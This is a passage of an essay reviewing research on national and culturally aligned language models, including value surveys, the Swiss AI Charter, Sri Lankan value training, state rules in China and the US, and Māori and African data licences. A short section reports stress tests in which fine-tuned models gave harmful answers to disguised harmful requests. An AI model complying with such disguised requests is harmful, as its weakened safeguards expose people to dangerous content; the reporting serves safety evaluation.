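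The Inglehart–Welzel map gave a similar result. With the default English prompts, all six Indian models were further from India than the United States is, so the average American's answers would have been a better guide to Indian values than any of the models' answers. Nguyen and Ahmad found that models' positions on this map shift with the wording of the prompt, so the exact distances are not very reliable. But the separate test on 94 questions supports the same conclusion.

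One of those questions is whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. Among Indians, 53% said it would be very or somewhat good and 17% said very bad. Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98%, while 63% of Americans chose it. Many Indians, and probably the Indian government, would be happy with Sarvam-M's answer. But a developer who wants the model to reject military rule is no longer trying to match the public, and should say so instead of claiming that the model reflects Indian values.

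Agarwal and colleagues blame the training data. Almost all the Indian models rely on example answers that developers translated from English, or on sets of local examples that are tiny compared with the pretraining text. The developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra, for instance, machine-translated English instructions into Hindi or other Indian languages. The study did not test this explanation by training a model on better data, but it fits Bhatia and colleagues' finding that models pick up the stances in their example answers.

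In a more practical final test, the study had 115 Indians write short essays on their favourite food, festival and public figure, and an email asking their boss for leave. Some wrote unaided, while others received suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M as they typed. Sarvam-M's first suggestion for a festival was usually Diwali and GPT-4o's was Christmas. But for food and public figures, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian, such as pizza and Oprah Winfrey. When one participant chose Independence Day, the model suggested celebrating with a barbecue.

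Essays written with Sarvam-M, the Indian model, resembled the unaided ones slightly more (average similarity 0.575) than those written with GPT-4o did (0.559). When the researchers added a sentence to the prompt telling Sarvam-M that the user was Indian, all its first suggestions became Indian, but the similarity hardly changed. They did not add this sentence for GPT-4o, so we don't know whether it would have eliminated Sarvam-M's lead.

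### Chinese, European and East Asian models

The Indian models are small, and most adapt someone else's work. China's developers have far more money and train large models themselves, so any effect of a model's home country on its values should be easier to find there. Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) report finding such an effect in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*. They asked two American models, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 70B, and two Chinese ones, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 72B, whether they agreed with statements from an online debating site. They scored the answers on the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, which include individualism and the acceptance of unequal power.

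The American models, answering in English, tended to agree that "Unpaid internships should be banned", while the Chinese models, answering in Chinese, tended to disagree. Negru and colleagues interpret this difference as greater Chinese acceptance of hierarchy. On all six dimensions, the two groups of models differed in the same direction as the two countries do in Hofstede's data.

But this comparison used only the statements on which the two groups had disagreed, which makes them look further apart than they are. Averaged over all the relevant statements, on a scale from −2 to 2 where negative scores reject unequal power, GPT-4.1 scored −0.10, Llama −0.52, DeepSeek −0.43 and Qwen −0.04. All four leaned towards equality, and the American GPT-4.1 was closer to the Chinese Qwen than to the American Llama. A model's origin may well affect some of its answers, and Qwen did fit the Chinese pattern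 fairly well. Still, the study doesn't contradict *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, because models can lean the same way and still differ slightly.

A wider comparison supports the idea that models share a lean. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) scores people and models on ten values and plots them together. The people fall into five types, ranging from the curious to those who respect authority, and countries differ mainly in how many people belong to each type. Models from different countries cluster tightly at the edge of the human range, with the large closed models nearest to the more optimistic and open-minded types. Smaller open models scatter less predictably. National models are often small and open, so they may fall outside the cluster without being close to their own public.

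European data give little sign of a home advantage either. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten models with 50,116 respondents to the 2023–24 European Social Survey, which covered 29 European countries and Israel. They asked each question 20 times and used the model's most frequent answer. Its agreement with a respondent on a question is

*A* = 1 − |*a*_person − *a*_model| / *R*

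where *R* is the number of points on the answer scale. If a person answers 8 and the model answers 5 on an 11-point scale, their agreement is 1 − 3/11 ≈ 0.73.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average agreement on the questions that every model answered, at 0.745. France's Mistral Large was second at 0.708, but Mistral Medium 3.5 scored only 0.581, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The choice of model seems to matter more than the continent it comes from, since the gap between the two Mistral models was much larger than the gap between the best American and best European models.

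The formula favours cautious answers, since an answer in the middle of the scale is never very far from anyone's. A high score could therefore mean that a model avoids extremes rather than that it reflects European views. Wightman and colleagues also asked all the questions in English, which may have lowered Mistral's match with French respondents. All ten models' answers tended to be closer to those of richer, better educated and more western Europeans.

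Yao and colleagues tested the most recent regional models, comparing three kinds of model with the participants in their Re³Culture dataset. Nine were leading general models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Five were regional: two from Japan, one each from LG and SK Telecom in South Korea, and Singapore's SEA-LION. The researchers made the third kind by fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model for one country at a time, on 222 to 2,060 examples. Some examples came from the World Values Survey, with the country's most common answer marked as correct. This teaches a model the majority's view and hides disagreement within the country.

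The researchers then measured how closely each model's values matched those of the whole community, and did the same for random samples of the participants, some containing only a fifth of the total. Even when told to answer as a member of the culture, the general, regional and fine-tuned models all matched the community substantially less closely than the human samples did. The models' simulated citizens also varied less than real ones.

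The regional models also matched the participants better when told to answer as locals. If LG's model already expressed Korean values by default, telling it to answer as a Korean should have made little difference. This evidence is weaker than it seems, though, because the default answers were in English and the role-played answers were mostly in the local language. Koreans would normally write to a Korean model in Korean, and its default answers in Korean might be closer to local values. Even where role-playing improved the match on questionnaires, it did not do so consistently on concrete situations.

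No study here found that national models clearly match their own publics' values better than other models do. Most of the studies used short survey answers, and none tested the largest models from South Korea's competition, so a newer or bigger model could still do better.

### A side effect on safety

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that the developer meant to keep. Llama's makers had trained it to refuse harmful requests. Chae and colleagues put ten such requests to the models, each in 75 disguised versions. Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 15.6% of these versions, Typhoon to 34.0% and Nordic-Llama to 70.8%.

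Both models started from Llama 3 8B, so the extra training is the likely cause. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the user doesn't intend it. These results show that developers who adapt a model for a country need to check that it keeps whatever they didn't deliberately change.

Some models that had not been adapted also had weak safety. Mistral's small model, Ministral, gave harmful answers 73.6% of the time, and Qwen2-72B 61.5%. The tests used only one method of attack, and the models are now old. Developers can also repair some of the damage, as Portugal's team tried to do by adding safety examples to Amália's training. This takes time and money beyond what a small national team already needs for the cultural work.

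### Languages that frontier models barely support

Defenders of national models can accept most of these results and still argue that the tests cover the wrong countries, because Koreans and Norwegians already have good foreign models. The case for a national model is strongest where the leading models can hardly write the language, and Chae and colleagues themselves say that supporting such languages is worthwhile.

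Their data support this up to a point. Llama 3 8B and Ministral had no training in Korean, and they scored 37.9% and 33.8% on the Korean questions. Thai speakers found Ministral's answers repetitive and often irrelevant, and gave it 1.5 for fluency, half Typhoon's score. A hospital in Bangkok that wanted a small model on its own computers in 2024 had good reason to prefer Typhoon to Llama 3 8B or Ministral.

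The argument fails against GPT-4o for every language in the study. GPT-4o wrote better Thai than the Thai model and got full marks from the Norwegian raters. However, Thai and Norwegian are fairly easy tests, because both have millions of speakers and a lot of text online.

Romansh, which only tens of thousands of people in Switzerland speak, is a harder case. Apertus translated it better than Llama 3.3 did, even though Llama had more knowledge of Switzerland. A public programme had provided something that a much richer company had not. But Llama 3.3 was never the best model available for translation, and today's frontier models may have caught up with Apertus. National and regional programmes don't always serve small languages well either. SEA-LION v4.8, for example, handles Khmer and Lao inefficiently.

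The reply is therefore convincing about language, at least for some small languages and for institutions that need to run their own model, but not about values. A better Romansh translation contains the same opinions as the German original, and none of these studies compared a model's judgements with those of Romansh speakers.

People who speak only a poorly supported language have the most to gain from a national model. Most Romansh speakers can ask ChatGPT a personal question in German, but a farmer with no second language may find that only the national model works in her language. She would then use it whatever its values. If its developers had translated their example answers from English, as several Indian teams did, she would get American advice in her own language and have no other model to compare it with.

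## Who decides which values a national model gets?

Someone has to decide what a national model should say about marriage, religion or protest. The case for giving that decision to the country, and not to a foreign company, usually rests on popular self-rule:

1. A people should set the values of the AI it uses.
2. The state speaks for the people.
3. The state should therefore set those values, by building its own model or by making rules for other developers.

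Supporters of Apertus, the Swiss model, make a good case for the first premise. Schlag argues that whoever controls a model's development controls how it behaves. He calls it undemocratic that a few private companies, mainly American and Chinese, now hold that power. Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now* (2026) argues that democracies need a public alternative to corporate AI. A resident of Ticino can vote against cantonal policies she dislikes, but she can't vote on OpenAI's policies.

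People in free countries don't vote on the values in novels or in a friend's advice, and a chatbot that helps with a family quarrel is more like a friend than a law. The argument for democratic control over a model's values is much stronger when a public body uses the model to deal with citizens, for example to answer questions about benefits, because citizens can't take those questions to a competitor. For private conversations, this argument supports at most offering people a model accountable to their own institutions and letting them decide whether to use it.

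Whether the state speaks for the people depends on how the values are chosen. Developers may write the values themselves, researchers may survey the public, or the state may prescribe them. A government can also negotiate with a foreign company, as the United Arab Emirates has reportedly done over its own version of ChatGPT.

### The Swiss AI Charter

The Swiss federal government funds and supports Apertus, but it did not choose the model's values. Andrea-Emilio Rizzoli, the director of a Swiss AI institute, said the developers wanted answers in line with the principles of Swiss democracy (USI, *Apertus*, 2025). They set out those principles in the Swiss AI Charter of August 2025, which is a little over two pages long. The project team wrote the charter, drawing on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, federalism and multilingualism, according to the technical report on the first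 version of Apertus, *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025).

The team then asked 163 Swiss residents how far chatbots should follow each of the charter's 11 articles. It recruited them through a laboratory at ETH Zurich and Prolific, a website for paid survey participants. In the table, "always" is the share who gave the strongest of five answers. "Agreement" is the share of yes answers, excluding people who were neutral or unsure.

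| Article | What the model should do | Always (%) | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Response quality | Be helpful and honest, and put accuracy before style | 75.2 | 99.4 |
| 2. Knowledge and reasoning | Cite evidence, separate fact from opinion and admit what is unknown | 87.1 | 99.4 |
| 3. Respectful communication | Accept several world-views as legitimate and avoid taking sides too soon | 70.3 | 95.4 |
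| 4. Preventing harm | Refuse dangerous requests and protect vulnerable people | 91.3 | 98.9 |
| 5. Value conflicts | Explain trade-offs openly and prefer the least invasive option | 67.6 | 97.5 |
| 6. Professional boundaries | Give background on law, medicine and finance, but no licensed advice | 61.8 | 92.6 |
| 7. Collective decisions | Favour consensus, local solutions and gradual change | 61.0 | 94.9 |
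| 8. Autonomy | Respect privacy and independent judgement | 72.6 | 96.4 |
| 9. Long-term orientation | Consider effects on later generations | 59.5 | 93.6 |
| 10. Human agency | Leave control with humans and seek no power of its own | 70.2 | 96.7 |
| 11. AI identity | Admit to being an AI and claim no feelings | 66.1 | 95.8 |

Agreement rates among the Swiss residents surveyed average 96.4% (the technical report gives 97.3%). Hernández-Cano and colleagues take this as a sign that the charter captures shared Swiss values. The rates support the weaker claim that residents found the charter acceptable, since they could reject an article but not propose one or choose between competing articles. The team also surveyed nobody outside Switzerland, and people in Portugal might agree just as strongly that a chatbot should be accurate and refuse to help with violence.

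The seventh article, a preference for consensus and local decisions, is probably the most recognizably Swiss. It is also one of the more contestable, since a campaigner for rapid climate action may not want her chatbot to favour steady, careful steps. The residents ranked the second article as the most important by a wide margin, and the seventh among the least important.

The public can have a larger part in writing a charter. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes Collective Constitutional AI, a method in which developers take the principles from public deliberation. A model trained this way showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on standard tests. The Swiss team has said it plans to open its charter to wider participation.

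### How a charter becomes training

A text this general leaves many decisions to the developers who apply it. For the first version of Apertus, they relied heavily on Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model from Alibaba.

The team first used Qwen to pick out training questions whose answers depend on a person's ideology. Its labels matched those of human volunteers 73% of the time. The volunteers, all from ETH Zurich and EPFL, were unanimous on only 52% of the questions. After the team added prompts from other sources, the controversial set contained 72,698 prompts, or 16% of the total. The team used the charter to judge answers to these prompts only. For the other 84%, it used a ready-made reward model based on Llama.

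Five models from the Llama and Qwen families then wrote answers to the controversial prompts. Some answers were in the voice of invented people, and others in that of a persona based on the charter. Apertus contributed ten answers of its own to each prompt. Qwen received the full charter with each answer and rated the answer from 1 to 9. The developers used the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability Qwen gave to each:

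score = Σ *k* × *p*(*k*)

If Qwen assigns a probability of 0.6 to a rating of 7 and 0.4 to a rating of 8, the score is 7.4. The developers also had Qwen compare the five best answers in pairs. The results guided Apertus's preference optimization.

No person rated the answers during this process. Schlag describes the judges as a diverse group of open-weights models, but the technical report names only Qwen for the charter ratings in the first version.

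How the judge interprets the charter can matter as much as the charter's wording. In 2009, Swiss voters banned the construction of new minarets. If a Muslim in Basel asked the model whether the ban was fair, an answer criticizing it could count as defending fundamental rights or as taking a contested partisan position. The charter requires the model to distinguish between the two, but in training the distinction would depend on Qwen's rating.

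The developers tested Qwen as a judge by having it rewrite good answers into progressively worse ones and checking whether its scores fell accordingly. This shows that Qwen can recognize answers it has itself made worse, but not that Swiss people would rate an answer about minarets as Qwen does.

The charter's role in the current version is less clear. Public AI, which hosts Apertus internationally, says in its announcement *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) that version 1.5 more closely follows the charter, now called the Apertus Charter. Swiss AI's model card, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, says that the charter governs the models' responses. According to EPFL's technical report, the developers added a separate training stage for the charter but released the 70-billion-parameter model without that stage. The larger model may have learned the charter's principles in other ways, but fine-tuning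 can't have contributed much, since only 88 of its 3.7 million text examples came from the charter, down from 226 in the first version.

### Forty values for Sri Lanka

Sri Lanka has no official list of national values. In *LKValues* (2026), Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues tried to derive one from a survey and train models on it. Most of the team works at Tianjin University in China, and two members are at Sri Lankan universities. A Chinese state research programme paid for the project.

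The researchers started with questions from the World Values Survey and two other questionnaires. They then asked seven chatbots, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, which other values were typical of Sri Lanka, and added 15, for a total of 51 candidates. Foreign models therefore helped decide what Sri Lankans would be asked about.

The survey was online for 30 days in Sinhala, Tamil and English. The researchers had hoped for 385 participants and got 205, of whom 162 were Sinhalese, the country's majority ethnic group. Only three were Burghers, a small community of partly European descent. They kept every value that more than half the respondents endorsed, which left 40.

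Respect for elders passed with 97.4% and family with 93.1%. Peace failed with 31.6%, democracy with 10.7% and opposition to corruption with 7.9%. These results are hard to take literally in a country where mass protests drove out a president in 2022, and Muthugala and colleagues don't do so. Many respondents called political freedom unimportant when asked about it by name, but supported it more strongly when a question described a situation. Question wording probably explains much of the result, but under the 50% rule the answers counted as if they were votes.

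Several values were also too close to the threshold to classify reliably. Equality passed with 52.5% and justice with 52.7%, while community failed with 46.9%. The researchers report margins of error of about five points at 85% confidence. At the more usual 95%, the margins would be about seven points, even if the volunteers had been a random sample of the population.

To turn the list into training data, the team had OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini label English-language Sri Lankan news stories with values and rewrite them as about 150,000 short scenarios. Google Translate produced the Sinhala version. The labels didn't fully follow the survey, because the keyword list for this step still included political freedom and peace, which had both failed.

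Minorities had less influence on the training than on the survey. Tamil speakers could answer the survey in their own language and so helped choose the models' values, but neither the training data nor the final test includes any Tamil. Muthugala and colleagues explain that building good data in a third language would have taken more resources, and they plan to add Tamil.

The format also leaves out disagreement. Each scenario comes with an explanation of how it supports a Sri Lankan value, and the researchers allowed no other verdict. In one scenario, a university enforces court orders and brings in the police against a "student siege". The data presents this as supporting the value of authority. The students might have said they were defending accountability, which is also on the list, but a model trained on this example learns only the university's side.

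The team fine-tuned three models and tested them on 1,000 questions in English and Sinhala. Each question presents two statements, and the model must say whether the first, the second, both or neither can be justified. Some models often answered in the wrong format, which counted as an error. The last two columns of the table correct for this by dividing each score by the share of valid answers.

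| Model | Before (%) | After (%) | Before, valid answers only (%) | After, valid answers only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, all parameters trained | 61.0 | 86.3 | 74.6 | 86.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, small added set trained | 61.0 | 79.0 | 74.6 | 79.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, small added set trained | 64.5 | 73.6 | 74.8 | 74.5 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B, small added set trained | 73.4 | 56.9 | 73.5 | 57.0 |

The larger Qwen model's improvement disappears once invalid answers are left out. It seems to have learned to answer in the right format, much like the Llama model in the earlier experiment with World Values Survey answers. More than half of the smaller Qwen model's largest gain also came from valid formatting, but the rest appears to be a real improvement on this test. Aya got much worse, although it did well at writing explanations. The researchers suggest it needed different training settings.

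Google's Gemma 4 31B, with no Sri Lankan training, scored 95.3%, higher than any of the fine-tuned models. That may reflect the test more than Gemma's grasp of Sri Lanka. One question asks how to respond peacefully to a colleague who is spreading false rumours about you. The choices are to talk to him privately or to spread a similar rumour about him. People in most countries would choose the same answer. Muthugala and colleagues acknowledge that many of the 40 values are widely shared elsewhere, and the models scored about the same whether they were asked to judge by Sri Lankan or by universal values.

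### Values by law in China and the United States

China's government sets values for AI directly. Its interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". The rules also ban content such as incitement to subversion or separatism.

A technical standard from February 2024, which became a national standard in November 2025, sets tests for these duties. Developers must keep one set of questions that their model should refuse and another that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second set includes questions about China's political system, so a developer can't comply by making the model refuse every political question.

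The behaviour of Chinese models partly fits these rules. DeepSeek V4 Flash refused most requests critical of China in *InfoOps Bench*, but QwQ-32B rarely refused the sensitive prompts in *R1dacted*. One possible reason is that the rules apply to public services, so a company may filter those and leave its downloadable model fairly unrestricted.

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* found American values in Chinese chatbots, so the rules seem to have changed what chatbots will say about the party and the state far more than how they judge private life. Developers can easily test whether a chatbot refuses a question, but "core socialist values" give them little guidance on what it should say when a daughter asks whether to move back home to look after her father.

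The United States has taken a narrower approach, through government purchasing. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requiring federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The second principle bars developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put these requirements into their contracts and to update their purchasing policies by March 2026.

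The order restricts a model's values without prescribing a full set. It is not entirely neutral, because it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma and gives no example from the political right. Companies are free to sell other versions to the public, but a company that wants to sell one model to everybody has a reason to build it to the government's standard.

The order's effect on answers is hard to judge. It targets partisan bias, which is different from American models' lean towards self-expression, and the versions sold to agencies may behave differently. The order also lets vendors meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions, which helps buyers spot bias but doesn't by itself change any answers.

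Neither country's legislature passed these rules. Chinese ministries and regulators issued theirs without having to answer to voters in a competitive election. Trump issued his order after winning such an election, which gives him a better claim to speak for the public, though few Americans are likely to have considered chatbot neutrality when they voted.

### Minorities and dissenters

The main objection to letting a state set a model's values is that the views of the majority or the government become the default for everyone else, including Indigenous peoples who dispute the state's authority over them. Country can also be a poor guide to what people believe. *DVMap* (2026) found that religion, income or occupation predicts some values much better than country does. Wightman and colleagues note that scholars still disagree about whether national culture is the main source of differences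 in values.

A foreign model may misrepresent the same people, but a foreign company can't arrest them. If a model treats student protests as a threat to authority, the students have more to fear when the government they are protesting against chose the model's values.

In *A Canadian Cloud Is Not Enough* (2026), the computer scientist Roy Ka-Wei Lee accepts the case for Canadian infrastructure but argues against building one set of "Canadian values" into AI. Canadians differ by province, generation, language and origin, and they may reasonably disagree about what is fair or harmful. Lee wants models that recognize these differences, disclose the assumptions behind their answers and let people challenge them. He also wants Canada to test for these qualities before it buys AI. Companies selling AI for important public services would have to report how well it works for different groups and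 how they consulted the communities concerned.

Elections are a limited check on a government that abuses its power over AI, though defenders of national models can point out that voters can remove it. Elections settle many issues at once, so a party's policy on chatbots will rarely decide the result. They also offer minorities the least protection, because the majority may want the answers that a minority objects to, as the vote on minarets suggests. And a government that can influence a model's answers about politics can influence the voters who are supposed to hold it to account.

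Courts are better placed to protect minorities, since a constitution can stop a majority from overriding religious freedom or equal treatment. But courts need a decision to review. A woman who loses a benefit because a model misunderstood her can appeal, and Lee proposes giving people in her position an explanation and a review by a human. If a chatbot advises deference to parents slightly more often than it otherwise would, no single answer is unlawful, and she would probably never notice.

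Publishing a charter lets critics object to specific principles. Anyone can read the Swiss charter, disagree with its preference for gradual change, and test whether Apertus follows it. For version 1.5, the developers also released the rated answers and the pairs they used in preference optimization, so outsiders can examine how answers were rated as well as the principles. China's rules are public too, but that helps dissenters little if they can't safely campaign against them.

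The most direct reply is that a national model need not take one side at all. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* lists three ways to build in more than one view:

- In Overton pluralism, the model presents a range of reasonable answers.
- In steerable pluralism, the user or operator can have it take a particular perspective.
- In distributional pluralism, its answers vary in proportion to the opinions of a population.

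Presenting a range of answers works well for many political questions, but someone still has to decide which answers are reasonable. If a woman asks whether she may marry outside her faith, should the answers include the view that her father can forbid it? Leaving it out may misrepresent her community, but including it may make the view seem respectable. A model that acts for a user, by booking a clinic appointment or replying to a relative, usually has to choose one action rather than present several.

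If a country splits 60/30/10 on a question, a model that answers in the same proportions gives one person in ten the least popular answer, whatever that person believes. Matching the population this way is sensible for a model that simulates opinion polls, but not for one that gives advice.

If the operator allows it, steering lets users choose the model's perspective, which is the best protection for a dissenter. It also weakens the argument for a national model, because users who can choose a perspective don't need the state to choose one for them. They can already ask a foreign model to answer from a Sri Lankan or Swiss point of view.

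## What can Indigenous data agreements control?

Māori are a minority in New Zealand, so a national model could match New Zealand opinion almost perfectly and still misrepresent them. Indigenous data agreements try to prevent this without relying on the state, by letting a people decide who may use its recordings, texts and other data, and for what purposes. This gives the people some control over companies and agencies that accept its terms, but perhaps very little over a model trained on other sources.

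### Why open data can work against a people

The best-known standard for such agreements is the CARE principles, which an international network published in 2019, according to the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025). The initials stand for four principles:

- Collective benefit: Indigenous peoples should gain from the data, for example through better services or new local industries.
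- Authority to control: they should govern data about their people, lands and resources.
- Responsibility: anyone who works with the data should show how it supports the people's self-determination.
- Ethics: the people's rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage, including later uses that nobody planned at the start.

*Using Indigenous Standards to Implement the CARE Principles* specifies that the first principle requires governments to actively support Indigenous communities in using the data.

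CARE complements FAIR, an older set of principles for making scientific data findable, accessible, interoperable (easy to combine with other data) and reusable. In the *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, the alliance objects that this emphasis on sharing ignores history and differences in power.

Much of the difference in power in AI comes from money. *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, a report from the University of Waikato in New Zealand, notes that Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 Nvidia chips costing $25,000 to $30,000 each. At those prices, the chips alone cost $400 million to $480 million. The Waikato researchers ran most of their experiments on consumer graphics cards. Even if both teams could download the same archive of Māori speech, only Meta could use it to train a frontier model.

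A large company with access to the Waikato team's archive could build a better product from it, win over the speakers and then decide on what terms they use software in their own language. Defenders of open data can reply that the team would still have its copy, but that wouldn't prevent this. In its slides, the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media (2022) predicts that companies with access to its data would profit while Māori "have the privilege of being 'saved'".

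### How Te Hiku Media built its own speech tools

Te Hiku Media, which belongs to five tribes in the far north of New Zealand, began in 1990 as a radio station in Kaitaia. The station wanted to help revive te reo Māori, the Māori language, which the government had suppressed for decades. Its staff interviewed elders on air and took tape recorders, and later video cameras, to important community meetings. The digitized archive holds around 1,000 hours of speech, according to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*.

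In 2013, elders and other native speakers met and resolved to nurture the region's own form of Māori and use new technology to keep it alive. The station, Te Hiku, launched its own website for the archive the next year. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), Te Hiku's own history, explains that the station avoids relying on the big platforms because uploading material to Google's services gives Google the right to create derivative works from it. These may include AI models that Google trains on the material and then sells.

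Transcribing the archive by hand was slow, so Te Hiku decided to build speech recognition software, which learns from recordings paired with transcripts. In 2018, Te Hiku launched a competition to collect recordings of people speaking te reo, and within ten days it had over 300 hours of annotated speech, The Spinoff reported. By comparison, *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) found only about 61 hours of public speech data for isiXhosa, a South African language with some eight million native speakers. Te Hiku attributes its success in gathering data to the trust it had built with Māori communities.

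Te Hiku has refused to give the data to outside companies or release it openly. It has used the data to build the first synthetic Māori voice, an automatic transcription tool called Kaituhi, and an app called Rongo that helps learners with their pronunciation.

The state paid for much of this work. A government fund supported the first speech tools, and in 2019 the business ministry funded Papa Reo, a platform of language tools. It was the only project in its funding scheme that was community-led, and the only one from outside a university. By 2022, Te Hiku had received $15 million in funding. Te Hiku still decides who gets access to the recordings, and the government couldn't order their release, but it could stop funding new tools.

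### What the Kaitiakitanga License permits and forbids

Te Hiku considers itself the recordings' *kaitiaki*, a word close in meaning to guardian, and doesn't claim to own them. Under this guardianship, or *kaitiakitanga*, it has duties to the speakers and their families and descendants, whereas an owner could usually sell the recordings to anyone. The Kaitiakitanga License turns those duties into terms of use, with a separate version for each tool.

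The table draws on Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, its *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License* and the version it wrote for Rongo. The API, or programming interface, lets other software use Te Hiku's language tools. The API's list of forbidden uses comes from *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024).

| Tool | What users may do | Main restrictions | Who guards the data |
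|---|---|---|---|
| Papa Reo API | Use the tools for purposes that fit Māori customs and values | No surveillance, tracking, mining of Māori data, building of Māori text or speech collections, or anything else contrary to Māori data sovereignty | Whoever submitted it, who may choose to share it to improve the service |
| Kaituhi | Transcribe recordings and share them within their own organization | No building of Māori datasets or language models | Whoever uploaded it |
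| Rongo | Practise pronunciation without sending recordings to Te Hiku | Te Hiku may use shared recordings only in line with Māori values and to preserve and promote the language | Te Hiku, once the user shares a recording |

The ban on building datasets is probably the most important restriction. Without it, a company could use Kaituhi to transcribe years of Māori television and train its own model on the transcripts, so Te Hiku would be helping a competitor replace it.

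Anyone who wants access to the API must sign a legally binding agreement not to use it for the forbidden purposes, but some of the terms are hard to apply. A developer can easily tell whether an app tracks people, but may not know whether Te Hiku would consider it in keeping with Māori customs. Te Hiku also calls the document a "living license" that it will change as necessary, which allows Te Hiku to respond to unforeseen uses but makes it harder for partners to plan.

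Te Hiku meets the condition of authority better than most national programmes do. Five tribes own it, elders set its purpose, and the people it recorded gave their consent. Its claim to authority is weaker outside the far north because New Zealand law recognizes the language as a treasure of the Māori people as a whole. Te Hiku has partly addressed this with an app that carries the country's tribal stations (21 in 2021) and leaves each station in control of its own material.

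### Licences for African languages

Te Hiku's licence mainly limits what people do with its tools, while the Esethu licence, from South Africa, mainly limits who can make money from the data without paying. The South African company Lelapa AI and the speech-data firm Way With Words released a set of isiXhosa recordings under the Esethu licence. Anyone may use the recordings for research and other non-commercial purposes if they credit the source and share whatever they build from the data on the same terms.

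Commercial users need a separate agreement. African companies have to request access but pay nothing, while others pay a fee. A company counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if it operates elsewhere but its largest shareholding is African. A firm in Nairobi therefore gets the isiXhosa data free, even if it has no more connection with isiXhosa speakers than a firm in Berlin does.

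All proceeds must go towards new datasets in isiXhosa or, if the two partners agree, another African language. Rajab and colleagues project that this could expand the collection from 10 hours to 893 in a year. They assume that monthly revenue starts at 1% of what the first dataset cost and grows by 20% a quarter. If that dataset cost *C*, revenue over the first year would be

3 × 0.01*C* × (1 + 1.2 + 1.44 + 1.728) ≈ 0.16*C*

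which would pay for about 1.6 more hours at the original price. To reach 893 hours, the project would need far more revenue or much cheaper recordings. Reinvestment may still be a good rule, but it won't produce a large dataset unless many foreign companies want to pay for the first one.

The framework is meant to leave ownership with native speakers, but the people who compiled the data remain its stewards, and the published extracts of the commercial agreement give isiXhosa speakers no vote on how the data is used. The eight speakers who made the recordings received fair pay. The licence therefore does more to provide collective benefit than to give speakers authority to control the data.

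Rajab and colleagues took inspiration for their licence from the Kaitiakitanga License and from the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, which African lawyers and researchers had written for African datasets. In *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, Marivate (2026) groups all three licences with CARE as ways for communities to keep ownership of their linguistic heritage and decide how others use it. Marivate helped to write both African licences, so he is not a neutral judge, but he acknowledges that such arrangements take a lot of time and trust, which slows data collection.

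A suitable licence can also lead a community to share more. An earlier project collected over 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect of Oshiwambo, with English translations. According to Rajab and colleagues, the team could not release them because it had no African-centred licence that would benefit the people who created the data.

### Agreements with governments

In New Zealand, some of these arrangements involve the state, and one gives Māori access to data the government holds. Te Kāhui Raraunga, a trust that works for a national forum of tribal leaders, runs a platform where tribes can use statistics from government agencies. Kukutai reports that tribes used local vaccination rates from the platform during the COVID-19 pandemic to decide where to concentrate their outreach.

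A New Zealand government lab also uses Te Hiku's Kaitiakitanga License, with Te Hiku's permission, as the default for Māori cultural content, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*. Staff embed the licence in images, reports and videos so that its conditions stay with the content.

The Far North District Council's *Tangata Whenua Data Privacy & IP Agreement Template* requires outsiders to get written approval for access and further permission for any secondary use, and it lets Māori withdraw access if someone misuses the material. Withdrawal is much harder to apply to AI than to a council report or a map. A developer can delete a recording from its files, but what a model learned from the recording stays in the parameters. To remove it reliably, the developer would have to retrain the model without the recording.

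Te Kāhui Raraunga plans to give Māori organizations storage that is independent of government (Mathieson, 2026, *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty*). This will strengthen their control over the data they keep there, but it can't recall copies that others already have.

A contract binds only the parties to it, so a company that collects Māori text from public websites has not promised Te Hiku anything. The law offers little protection in such cases. Many Māori base their claim on the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement with the British Crown that upholds Māori authority over treasured things, and they increasingly count data among these. But New Zealand had no law on Māori data sovereignty when Kukutai wrote in 2024, and its Privacy Act did not recognize collective privacy. The New Zealand Human Rights Commission's *AI and Digital Technologies* recommends making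 Māori data sovereignty a foundation of national policy, but Te Hiku cannot enforce that recommendation in court.

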